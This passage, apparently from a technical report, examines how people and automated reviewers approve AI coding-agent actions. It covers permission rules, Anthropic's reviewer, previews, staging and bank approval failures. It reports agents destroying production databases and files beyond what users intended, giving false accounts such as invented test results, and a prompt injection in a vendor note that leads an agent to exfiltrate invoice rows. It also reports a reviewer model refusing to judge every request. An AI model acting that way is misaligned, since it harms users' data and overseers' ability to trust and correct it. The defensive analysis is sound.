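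In the main experiment, six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so participants had more reason to look for one than approvers who see a harmful request once a month. The model also counts only time, which suits work that the agent can redo but leaves out irreversible harm, such as that from an email sent to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory stops before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. Their results support using periodic checks to keep long, correctable work on course, but not as a substitute for asking a person before an irreversible step.

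### Sorting actions in advance

A workable procedure is to sort actions beforehand by three properties: whether someone can reverse them, how large the loss could be, and whether they reach beyond the user's own systems. This is necessary because nobody can estimate the chance of harm, the loss and the chance that a reviewer would catch the mistake for each command as it appears. If someone can reverse an action, the only harm from a wrong approval is the work of undoing it. When an action reaches beyond the user's systems, outsiders may bear the loss, and the user can't recall data or money from systems that belong to someone else.

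Here is how the shop might sort its agent's actions:

| Action | Reversible? | Possible loss | Reach | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the customer database to an unknown server | No | Very large | Outside the shop | Forbid |
| Read code or edit it in the project folder | Yes, through version history | Small | None | Allow |
| Try the cleanup script on a copy of the database | Yes, by discarding the copy | Small | None | Contain |
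| Install software that the project already lists | Mostly | Moderate | Brings in outside code | Review automatically |
| Correct the wording of 200 named product pages | Yes, with some work | Moderate | Customers see it | Approve as part of a plan |
| Delete customer accounts in the live database | Only from a backup | Large | Customers | Ask |

The shop should first forbid actions the task never requires and allow those that can't do much harm. Next it should contain the remaining actions or make them reversible where possible, for example by staging the changes. An automated reviewer suits actions that are too numerous to ask a person about and whose danger can be recognized from the command or the user's instructions. A person can approve a series of similar actions as part of a plan, provided that the plan names the targets and the harness blocks actions on any others. The questions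 left for a person should be few and concern something that person knows, such as whether a dormant account belongs to a customer with an unpaid invoice.

`python3` belongs in every row of the table, depending on the script, so sorting by tool name is not enough. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports a test in which a language model sorted 120 tools by their names, descriptions and input formats. In simulated bans on one kind of action at a time, the model's labels failed to stop 14% of the tools that the ban should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When the model classified ten difficult tools repeatedly, its action labels for five of them changed. When nobody knows what a call will do, it is safer to treat it as irreversible until someone finds out.

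An agent's earlier actions also affect the chance of harm. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) replayed recorded agent sessions to see which actions different rules would have held for approval. A rule that distinguished only reading from writing held 18 of 29 attack actions. A guard that also took account of the session so far held all 29, and the two would have asked for approval about equally often in 1,209 harmless runs (1,904 times against 1,895). All 11 extra cases depended on how the guard treated exposure to web content, and when the test treated ordinary web reading differently, the guard held only 18. The comparison is therefore narrow, but it supports asking more readily after an agent has read material from strangers.

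### When users write the rules

In a study of 113 people who did not work in software, Yan compared three approaches, one of which let users choose which actions they were asked about. Everyone supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an automated reviewer referred to it, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group began by writing standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

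| | Asked every time (34 people) | Automated reviewer (44) | Written rules (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| All overreach that ran | 40% | 46% | 60% |

After statistical adjustment, written rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than asking every time (95% interval 8 to 32). The 14.5-point gap between written rules and the automated reviewer was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

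Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Most of the overreaching actions therefore triggered prompts, and participants approved them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. The clearest missed opportunity was private information. No task required the agent to read any, so "never" would not have prevented the agent from completing a task, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

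It's unclear why people with written rules approved more of what they saw. They saw only the actions their own rules sent back to them, so the 67% leaves out the most cautious people, who had chosen "never". But that can't explain the whole difference, because 60% of all overreach in this group ran even when automatic refusals are counted. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already set the limits. Yan's data can't confirm this, because participants reported high control in all three groups and their ratings did not reliably differ.

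These results also complicate the argument for fewer prompts. People in the automated-reviewer group approved almost half of the overreach they were asked about, even though it made up seven of the ten prompts. Some may have been happy to buy $12 travel insurance that they hadn't asked for. Yan measured whether an action went beyond the task, which doesn't always mean the user would regret it. The day was also a simulation that took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages.

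Choosing "ask" arguably only postpones a decision. Yan suggests that before users choose it, an interface should show them typical actions that would trigger a prompt. It could also offer narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient. Yan would let the system propose such rules after repeated approvals and have the user confirm them. That confirmation would need some care, since people may have stopped reading the requests they keep approving.

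### How Anthropic's automated reviewer works

Claude Code sends most of these questions to a separate language model. After applying the user's standing rules, the harness allows most actions that only read files or edit them in the project folder. It sends most of the rest, mainly shell commands and network requests, to the separate model.

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's tool calls, except those that only look things up. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't argue for a dangerous action, and the results because a file or web page may contain hostile instructions. As a result, the reviewer sometimes lacks facts it needs. For example, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer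 can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

The shop's command could have the same problem. If the agent wrote `cleanup.py` during the session, the reviewer can read the code in the tool call that created the file. If the script was already there, the reviewer, like the developer, can see the command but not the code or the database. It might still block the command, because its default rules cover production deployments and migrations.

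The review starts with a quick filter that leans towards blocking but still clears most actions. A slower second stage then reasons about the actions the filter flags. This second stage cuts the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raises the share of real overreach missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it.

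Anthropic divides blocked actions into hard and soft denials. No instruction to the agent can override a hard denial, which by default covers sending private data outside the organisation. A user who wants such an action has to leave the automated mode or run the command personally. Soft denials cover destructive actions such as a force-push, which overwrites a shared record of code changes. The user can lift a soft denial by describing the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" is specific enough, but "clean up the repo" is too vague.

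After a block, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer route. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user for approval. Approving the action it asks about turns the reviewer back on. The rule for asking supports a question here, because the user may well know whether the agent is persisting with something dangerous or the reviewer has misunderstood the work. In an unattended run there is nobody to ask, so the blocked action is not carried out.

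### What the production figures can support

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of the others, which seems to favour the reviewer. Anthropic rated harm from 0, for a reversible change to a local file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company, and counted 7 or more as serious. Sessions under manual approval had the higher rate at every level of severity.

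However, these are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't state how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 60 of which ended in serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 950 sessions in manual mode and 2,500 in the other, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if, for example, the systems also flagged dangerous attempts that the reviewer had blocked. Differences in flagging could also hide part of the reviewer's advantage.

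Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The figures are consistent with the reviewer preventing harm, but they can't establish how much harm it prevents.

### Objections to automated reviewers

In a note on *Simon Willison's Weblog* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison accepts that the reviewer is better than constant prompts but notes that it still missed 11% of the planted commands. The human testers missed 86%, but that comparison doesn't help anyone who already approves carefully. The commands the reviewer missed were also clearly dangerous. Willison's example of a harder case is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before running the tests. The command looks like routine preparation, but the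 program it starts steals data.

Another objection is that Anthropic sells the agent, built the reviewer and published the evidence for it. The company can point to outside testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases, and the reviewer's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models through hostile content, and none succeeded with the reviewer on. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the reviewer, so the test shows little about what the reviewer adds. Because Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs evaluation and worked with Apollo on the other, Willison asked for more independent confirmation.

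An independent test from November 2026 gave much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope (54%). The reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approved 78 of 84 (93%), and the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 28 of 35 (80%). The reviewers also blocked 10% to 37% of permitted actions, and none blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

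These figures come from tasks that were ambiguous on purpose. In one, the user asks the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose. The answer key permits removing only the user's own files, but nothing the reviewer receives mentions that limit. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool results, so a person who knew only the request might have approved them too.

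When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the permitted environment, owner and component, the reviewers' approval rate for those actions fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20–26% for Codex. Wrongful blocks fell to 2–3%. When the agents themselves received the sentence, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

This is a strong argument for asking the user a different question. The user knows the answer to "Only your own files?", and answering it once at the start covers every later deletion. In terms of the rule, the catch rate is high and the burden on the user is low. The test overstates how well the method works, because the added sentences came from the answer key and were therefore complete, whereas real users will forget some limits. Stating a clear limit also doesn't guarantee that it will be followed. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 medium-risk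 actions as poorly authorised and still approved 16 of them, usually because it judged that the damage would be small or reversible.

Using a stronger reviewer, or adding another, has limited promise. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer, misses on the 24 forbidden actions fell from 10 to 1. But the model refused to judge any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Wrongful blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

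Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, found a similar problem when they tested reviewers on identical operations with and without valid permission. In one set-up, a small model gave no usable verdict on at least 117 of 160 requests, and each failure stopped the operation just as a correct refusal would. In another test, a second reviewer blocked the only request the first had wrongly approved, but also vetoed 171 of 767 legitimate requests.

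Users also find it hard to predict what a reviewer will do. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 actions from the original requests in three rounds, and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. The reviewer treats a user's message such as "don't push" as a reason to block uploads of code, but it rereads the conversation each time, so the instruction may be lost if the harness condenses a long session and drops that message.

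Anthropic recommends a standing rule for anything that must never happen, because the harness applies such rules before the reviewer sees the action. The outcome is then predictable for commands that match the rule, though an agent can word the same command in a way that doesn't match. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm. The shop could do this for most of the cleanup by giving the agent a copy of the customer database and no password to the live one.

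## Working out what an action will do before it runs

Even if the shop's agent does most of its work on a copy, the cleanup must eventually delete accounts in the live database, and someone has to approve that. Before `python3 cleanup.py --env prod` runs, a person or a program has to find out how many accounts it will delete and whose they are.

### Why a command doesn't reveal its effects

The effects of the shop's command depend on a file that the prompt doesn't show. Other commands depend on code that is further away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues' analysis of 290 reports, gives the example of `cargo build`, which compiles a program written in Rust. If the program depends on a malicious package, that package's build script can read the user's private login key and change the shell's settings, although the prompt would show only a routine build command.

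One program can also do very different things with different arguments. The command `prisma migrate diff`, from the database management tool Prisma, compares versions of a database's structure. In July 2026 a coding agent ran it while repairing a personal project and passed the live database's address in the argument meant for a disposable database. Prisma dropped all 22 tables, according to the developer's account in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). Someone who knew the command as a comparison tool would probably have approved it.

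An action's effects also depend on settings and files. Prisma describes a case where a request about a single field ended with 87 dropped tables because a settings file pointed at production. In TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* (2026), a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which look like folders but lead to files stored elsewhere. It followed them and deleted the live files. The developer has since deleted the original post, so the details are hard to check, but the mechanism is ordinary, and the same deletion would have been harmless in a folder without junctions.

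A preview therefore has to be based on the command, the code it starts and the current state of the system. Filters that match the wording of commands check only the command itself, and Zhong and colleagues found that such filters played a part in 52 of the 290 reports. Commands can also be needlessly hard to read. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it proposed a long script with its own error checks and offered to stop asking for approval to run `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file.

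### What the 290 reports contain

Zhong and colleagues collected public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 on 13 harnesses, mostly from the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had done damage.

Some of the 31 reports with uninformative prompts, which showed a command but not its effects, are also among the 80 with automatic approval. Zhong and colleagues argue that too many such prompts lead people to allow everything. This is plausible, but the reports can't establish it because nobody compared these users with others who had seen better prompts.

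The harm was often permanent. Where recoverability was known, 40% of cases were unrecoverable (23% with total loss and 17% with partial loss), 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, so a copy of the project folder would not have been enough to undo it. Version history cannot always undo the harm either, because Git, the usual tool for it, leaves out files the user has told it to ignore, and an agent can delete the history itself. In the case of the 48,000 files, SC Media UK reported that the agent also damaged the Git history beyond recovery.

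Agents were unreliable at reporting what they had done. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. This is another reason not to base a preview on the agent's own description.

People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, so the 40% probably overstates how often such harm is permanent. The reports also don't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody counted the sessions without any.

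### A production database lost after a reasonable suggestion

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering. On 26 February 2026 he lost the database behind its courses, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. He describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (Grigorev, 2026) and in Rootly's interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

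Grigorev was using Claude Code to run Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers, databases and other cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. Grigorev had moved to a new laptop and left this file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of any resources and planned to create about a hundred. He expected five or six. He had turned permission prompts off, so the agent had already started creating them while he was taking in the number, but he stopped it.

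He then told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied the old state file across in an archive. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the new state file with the old one, which listed the production system, but Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then proposed running `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates one at a time. In the interview he recalls thinking this made sense, and in the written account he says he didn't stop it. The command removed the database, the network and the rest of the production system.

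Grigorev had seen the name of the command and the agent's reason for it. Neither account mentions a list of what the command would destroy. According to HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, `terraform destroy` creates a plan of the deletions, and by default Terraform asks for approval before applying a plan. Grigorev's timeline refers to an "auto-approve" command, which skips that step. The plan would have listed the production database. An unexpectedly long list had made him stop the agent an hour or so earlier, so he might well have stopped it again if he had seen the plan.

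Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake began the trouble, but the same `terraform destroy` command would probably have removed only the duplicates if the agent had run it before unpacking the archive.

When Terraform deleted the database, Amazon's cloud service also deleted the database's automatic backups, which Grigorev had not known would happen. Terraform's plan might not have shown this second loss, because the plan covers the resources Terraform manages and the backups belonged to Amazon's service. Amazon's support staff found a hidden copy and restored it after 24 hours, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. Grigorev no longer lets the agent run Terraform commands. He generates a plan, reads it and runs the command himself.

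### Reading the arguments

The cheapest preview comes from the tool call itself. For some tools this is nearly enough. A refund call names an order and an amount, and an email call contains the recipients and the text, so the harness can show most of what will happen without running anything. (It can't tell from an address alone whether the user supplied it or a hostile web page did.)

Simple comparisons can help a lot. A harness could have compared the target's address with the production database's and warned that the agent was about to use production as a disposable database. For the shop's command, though, the arguments show only that the target is production. Reading the script would also reveal the rule it applies, perhaps that an account is inactive if nobody has logged in for a year. Someone would still have to query the database to find out how many accounts fit that rule.

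### Dry runs and plans

In a dry run, a program works out what it would do and reports this without doing it. Terraform's plan is an elaborate example. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that Terraform reads the current state of the real resources, compares it with a written description of what they should be, and lists the changes that would make them match.

The plan's accuracy depends on what Terraform compares. If a user skips the first step, reading the current state of the infrastructure, to save time, the plan may miss changes that someone made outside Terraform. A missing state file is a bigger problem, because Terraform then has no record of what it already built. Grigorev's state file was missing, so his first plan correctly reported that Terraform would build a second copy of a system that already existed.

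Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, offers a dry run that is closer to a real run. According to *KEP-576* (2018), the Kubernetes design document for the feature, a dry-run request goes through all the normal checks and modifications, and the server skips only the final step, saving the result. If a real request would fail because an object already exists, the dry run fails too. But a dry run may not show how other systems would respond. Knative, an extension of Kubernetes, doesn't contact external systems during one.

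An approver can use a dry run only if someone has written one for the program, and then has to trust that person's code. If the shop's agent wrote `cleanup.py` and its `--dry-run` option, the preview would come from the agent too, and one misunderstanding about which accounts are inactive could affect both the preview and the deletion. The shop would do better to get its figures from the database, which the agent didn't write.

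A command that makes changes is also easy to mistake for one that only reports. The agent in the Prisma case destroyed 22 tables with a comparison command. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` command reports how the database carries out a statement. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, it also executes the statement, so using it to preview a deletion would delete the rows.

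### Running the deletion and rolling it back

The same documentation recommends a safe way to do this, which relies on a transaction. A transaction is a group of changes that a database either keeps together or discards together. For the shop, a simple version would look like this:

```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_login < '2025-12-05';
ROLLBACK;
```

The first line opens the transaction. The second deletes the rows, and the database reports how many it deleted. The third rolls back the deletion, which restores the rows. Unlike an estimate, this count comes from actually deleting current data. Before the rollback, the harness can also run other queries, such as checking which other tables lost rows because they depended on the deleted accounts.

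To preview the script itself, the harness would have to run it inside a transaction that the script can't commit. Otherwise the script may save its own changes before the rollback. The rollback undoes only database changes, so if the script also sends each customer a farewell email, the emails still go out. Crunchy Data's *Sequence Manipulation Functions*, a page of PostgreSQL documentation, explains that a rollback doesn't reset the counters that number new records. That rarely matters for a deletion. A bigger problem is that any checks the database postpones until the commit never run during the preview.

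A trial on the live system can also delay its users. The database locks the deleted rows until the rollback, so a customer trying to update one of those accounts has to wait. Changes to a table's structure are riskier. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) describes how such a change can wait behind a slow report while every new query on the table waits behind the change. The shop can probably accept having inactive accounts locked for a few seconds, but a structural change to the orders table is safer to try on a copy.

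### Running it in a copy

Running a script in a copy can reproduce everything the script does, as long as the copy contains the things it touches. PostgresAI, which sells software for copying databases, tested this on changes proposed by language models. The models first worked alone on pairs of PostgreSQL servers under load and caused 13 measured harms. PostgresAI then replayed their changes, using a fixed program to rehearse each one on a copy and a second model to review the results. This procedure blocked 12 of the 13 harms and approved 377 of 378 other changes.

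PostgresAI had already studied these cases, so the procedure would probably do worse on new ones. The figures also combine the rehearsal with the second model's review, so they don't give a catch rate for the rehearsal alone.

The failures show what a test copy leaves out. Dropping a table takes milliseconds on a copy with 128 rows, but dropping a production table of 5.1 tebibytes can hold up the standby server that mirrors the database. One model removed indexes, which speed up searches, because they appeared unused on the main server, but a second server relied on them. Another model, acting as a reviewer, saw a change finish quickly on a small table and approved it despite a dangerous lock.

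Running the action on a full-size copy of the shop's database would give a reliable count of deleted accounts but would show little about checkout delays for customers. The shop would also have to disconnect the copy from its email and payment services, or the test could email real customers.

### Staging and YoloFS

An agent that tries an action on a copy of the system has to repeat it on the real one after approval, whereas staging lets the approver review the exact changes that will take effect. Zhong and colleagues built a staging system for files, called YoloFS, which sits between the agent and the computer's real filesystem.

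When an agent edits a file, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate store and leaves the original unchanged. It records deletions and renames without carrying them out. The agent sees the files as if its changes had been made, so it can continue working. At the end, the user gets a list of everything added, modified, deleted or renamed, and can commit the changes to the real filesystem or discard them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

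By default, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent what that command changed. An agent that finds unexpected damage can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can still inspect them and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

Snapshots can't help once a program has read a secret. To protect secrets, YoloFS uses what Zhong and colleagues call progressive permission, so the user doesn't have to write all the rules at the start. When a command tries to open a file that needs permission, YoloFS pauses the command and prompts the user, who can answer once or save a rule for the file or its folder. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

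In the `cargo build` example, YoloFS would ask the user whether the program may read the private login key, rather than whether to allow the build, and that question is much easier to answer. If the user refused, the agent would see the blocked access and any changed files, return to the previous snapshot and look for a different package.

### How well YoloFS worked

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. For instance, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. Some of these effects could be found by reading a short script, but others were inside compiled programs with no readable source.

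Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. Codex asked the user in all 11, but its prompts showed the command without its hidden effect, so Zhong and colleagues didn't count them as successes. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in eight tasks, without being told to look for it.

In the other three, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent considered normal. In another task, an installer overwrote the project's settings, and the agent judged the new ones safe. YoloFS still held these changes back, so a user could have rejected them. No people took part, so it is unknown whether users would have done so. The damage in these cases also looked the most like part of the job, and approvers have a poor record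 even with plainly dangerous commands.

The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to spot. In a project with thousands of changed files, both the agent and the user would have more to read.

The second test used 112 routine tasks, each with one operation such as copying or deleting a file. A program acted as the user and allowed every request.

| | Tasks completed | Requests to the user per task |
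|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS cut Claude Code's requests for approval by more than half, but this only matched Codex, which runs commands in a sandbox and asks when one has to leave it. The count excludes the list of changes that YoloFS users have to review at the end of a session. The main benefit of YoloFS may be the quality of its questions more than their number.

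YoloFS wouldn't preview the shop's cleanup, because it stages changes to files on the agent's own computer. The customer accounts are on a database server, and a request to delete them travels over the network.

### What nobody can stage

A harness can hold back an email or a payment, but it can't send either provisionally. *Atomix* (2026) proposes delaying an agent's effects on other systems when they can wait, letting reversible effects happen and compensating for them if the task fails, and blocking irreversible effects until the whole task is ready to commit. This prevents an email from being sent too early only if someone has correctly classified sending it as irreversible.

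*Cordon* (2026) similarly holds external effects until it has checked the whole task, and treats them as irreversible once released. This causes problems when later steps depend on the result of a held action. If the agent needs a payment's confirmation number to book a delivery, it can't finish the task while the payment is on hold, so the approver has to decide before the rest of the work is done.

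An agent can compensate for some actions without undoing them. A refund returns a customer's money but leaves the charge on their statement, and people still remember an email after an apology for it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, points out that agents often can't reverse such effects because they don't own the systems involved. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back changes.

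A leaked secret is even harder to undo, because the harm is done once the wrong person reads it. A preview can show the recipient, the amount or the file before these actions run, but protection then depends entirely on the approver's decision.

### The time a preview takes

Previews of file changes can be quick. *Planarian* (2026), another system for saving an agent's state, took a snapshot after every tool call in nine system-administration tasks and added 1% to the running time, compared with 20% for full snapshots. Most of these tasks changed few files, so the slowdown might be greater in tasks that change more.

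Databases can take much longer to copy. Since his accident, Grigorev has had a fresh copy of his production database built every night from the latest backup. This takes 20 to 30 minutes, which is too long to wait before every command, but an approver can use the overnight copy without waiting.

In the rule for asking, a preview adds to the cost of the question but should raise the catch rate. The earlier example put the expected loss from the shop's cleanup at $1,000 and the catch rate at 14%. If a preview raised the catch rate to 50%, an invented figure, it would save another $360 in expected losses. That would pay for several minutes of a developer's time, but a preview of `npm test` would never save enough to justify them.

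### The shop's preview

The harness first runs `cleanup.py` on a copy of the database with no network access, to check that it finishes and does nothing unexpected to other tables. It then runs the script on the live database, without access to anything else, in a transaction that it rolls back. Before the script deletes any accounts, the harness saves their account numbers, because deleting an account may also delete its orders.

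| Effect or circumstance | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Customer accounts deleted | 41,200 | Count the rows deleted in the transaction, then roll back |
| Deleted accounts with open orders | 1,300 | Look up the saved account numbers in the orders table before the deletion |
| Deleted accounts under a legal hold | 85 | Compare the saved account numbers with the legal department's list |
| Age of the last backup | 9 hours | Read the backup system's log |
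| Effects outside the database | Unknown | Neither trial run could reach outside services |

The transaction gives the first figure, but that number alone might not worry anyone, since the task was to delete inactive accounts. The open orders show that the script's definition of "inactive" is wrong for some customers. Looking at a few examples would be a poor substitute for these lookups, because ten accounts picked at random would include one with an open order only about 27% of the time, and one under a legal hold about 2% of the time.

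A legal hold is an instruction to keep records because of a lawsuit or an investigation. Running the script in a copy, or staging its changes, would not show the 85 protected accounts if the only record of the hold is a list in the legal department. Someone has to connect that list to the preview beforehand. The two groups may also overlap, so the approver shouldn't add their counts together.

Restoring the backup would lose up to nine hours of the shop's changes, and the log doesn't prove that the backup works. Grigorev's log also showed a backup from the night before, but it had disappeared with the database. He now tests each nightly backup by running a simple query on it.

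The last line should stay in the preview even though it contains no figure, because without it an approver could assume that the script sends nothing. Terraform marks values that it can't determine in advance as "known after apply", as a sample plan from HashiCorp shows. Kubernetes is stricter, because some of its add-ons can change other systems while they check a request. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* explains that a dry run fails unless every add-on involved has declared that it won't make such changes during a dry run. The shop could similarly refuse to run the cleanup until someone has established whether the script contacts customers.

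## Showing the consequences so that a person can judge them

An accurate preview helps only if the approver sees the figures that matter and knows what to compare them with. In August 2020, three people at Citibank approved a transaction that should have sent less than $8 million out of the bank but sent about $900 million. The payment program showed one of them a confirmation warning, but the warning didn't include the amount.

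### Three reviewers and a missing number

Citibank handled the payments on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. On 11 August 2020, the bank meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. It also sent them the whole outstanding loan, according to *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the opinion of a US appeals court, the Second Circuit, in the lawsuit that followed.

Some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one that day. The easiest way to process this in Flexcube, the bank's payment program, was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying everything and direct the $894 million of principal to an internal "wash account". Flexcube sent every payment out by wire by default, so to keep the principal in the bank, an employee had to enter the wash account in three fields: FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. The employee who set up the payment filled in only PRINCIPAL.

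Citibank required a colleague to check the payment entry and a senior manager to give final approval. The manager replied: "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." Both reviewers and the person who entered the payment believed that setting the PRINCIPAL field was enough.

Flexcube then showed the checker a warning that "Funds will be sent out of the bank" and a prompt to continue. The checker clicked "YES" because the interest was supposed to leave the bank. The warning would also have been true of the correct payment, so it gave the checker no reason to stop.

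Three reviewers who each independently miss half of all errors let through only one error in eight. At Citibank, the reviewers shared a mistaken belief about the program and confirmed it to each other by email, so the extra reviews added almost nothing. A useful warning would have shown the $901.7 million leaving the bank next to the $7.8 million it meant to send. Even that might not have been enough without showing where the money was going, because when screenshots taken afterwards listed $894 million under "Amount Paid", the employee who had set up the payment assumed this meant the bank's internal wash account.

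The checker found the error the next morning during a routine comparison of expected and actual payments. Some lenders returned about $385 million, but others refused to return about $500 million. A trial court let them keep it in 2021, and the Second Circuit overturned that ruling in September 2022.

Another case from the same banking group shows that a total by itself can do little to prevent a mistake. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading firm wanted to sell $58 million of shares, but entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of the dollar value. This created an order for $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which the FCA, the UK financial regulator, fined the firm.

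When a Citigroup trader mistakenly entered an oversized order, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with 18 visible at a time. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. The Bank of England's *Final Notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* remarks on how easily traders could click through such pop-ups. Fixed limits cancelled $248 billion of the order. A final confirmation box then showed a total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK". The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and it lost $48 million.

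The trader had checked the value earlier, but only in one field. Because a price feed was unavailable, the program had multiplied the quantity by −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which the trader took for the expected value. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total. A blank field with a message that no price was available would have done less harm.

Eleven minutes after placing the order, the trader checked a risk report, expecting a positive position of about $1.1 billion, and found a negative one of $800 million. In both cases, someone noticed the error by comparing the result with what they had expected. An approval screen can show that comparison before the action runs. For amounts that nobody should approve, a fixed limit is safer. The FCA found that a limit on the order's total value would have prevented the incident, and the firm's New York desk had used one since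 2013.

### A permitted step that completes a forbidden task

An approval request can look normal in every detail even when the action is forbidden. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. Several steps later, the agent asks for approval to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Sending the file is forbidden because it contains the raw invoice rows, which the approval prompt doesn't show.

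Hossain and colleagues call a violation cumulative when the approver can recognise it only by connecting the request with earlier steps. In a local violation, such as sending a file to a prohibited recipient, the problem is visible in the request itself.

Their system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, combines an approval screen with a monitor that tracks where data came from. The monitor records the tool calls that the agent actually makes, with their arguments and effects, and ignores the agent's own description of its work. When a step reads files *z*₁ to *z*ₖ and writes a new file *z*′, the new file inherits the origins of all of them:

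*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

Here *L*(*z*) is the set of origins of a file *z*. The set is deliberately cautious, because it can include files that the agent read without copying anything from them. Origins alone can't settle the invoice case, since the permitted totals also come from the raw rows. The monitor therefore has to check what each step did with the data and compare the result with the user's restriction.

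Before a consequential action, the monitor works out the combined effect of that action and the steps leading up to it. If its record of the relevant data is incomplete, the verdict is "unknown". If the record is complete, the verdict is "violation" when the effect breaks the user's policy and "allowed" when it doesn't. The monitor checks for completeness first, so it can't treat a gap in the record as permission. For example, if `report.csv` had passed through a program the monitor couldn't observe, the verdict would be "unknown" even if nothing else looked wrong.

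Four principles determine what the approver sees:

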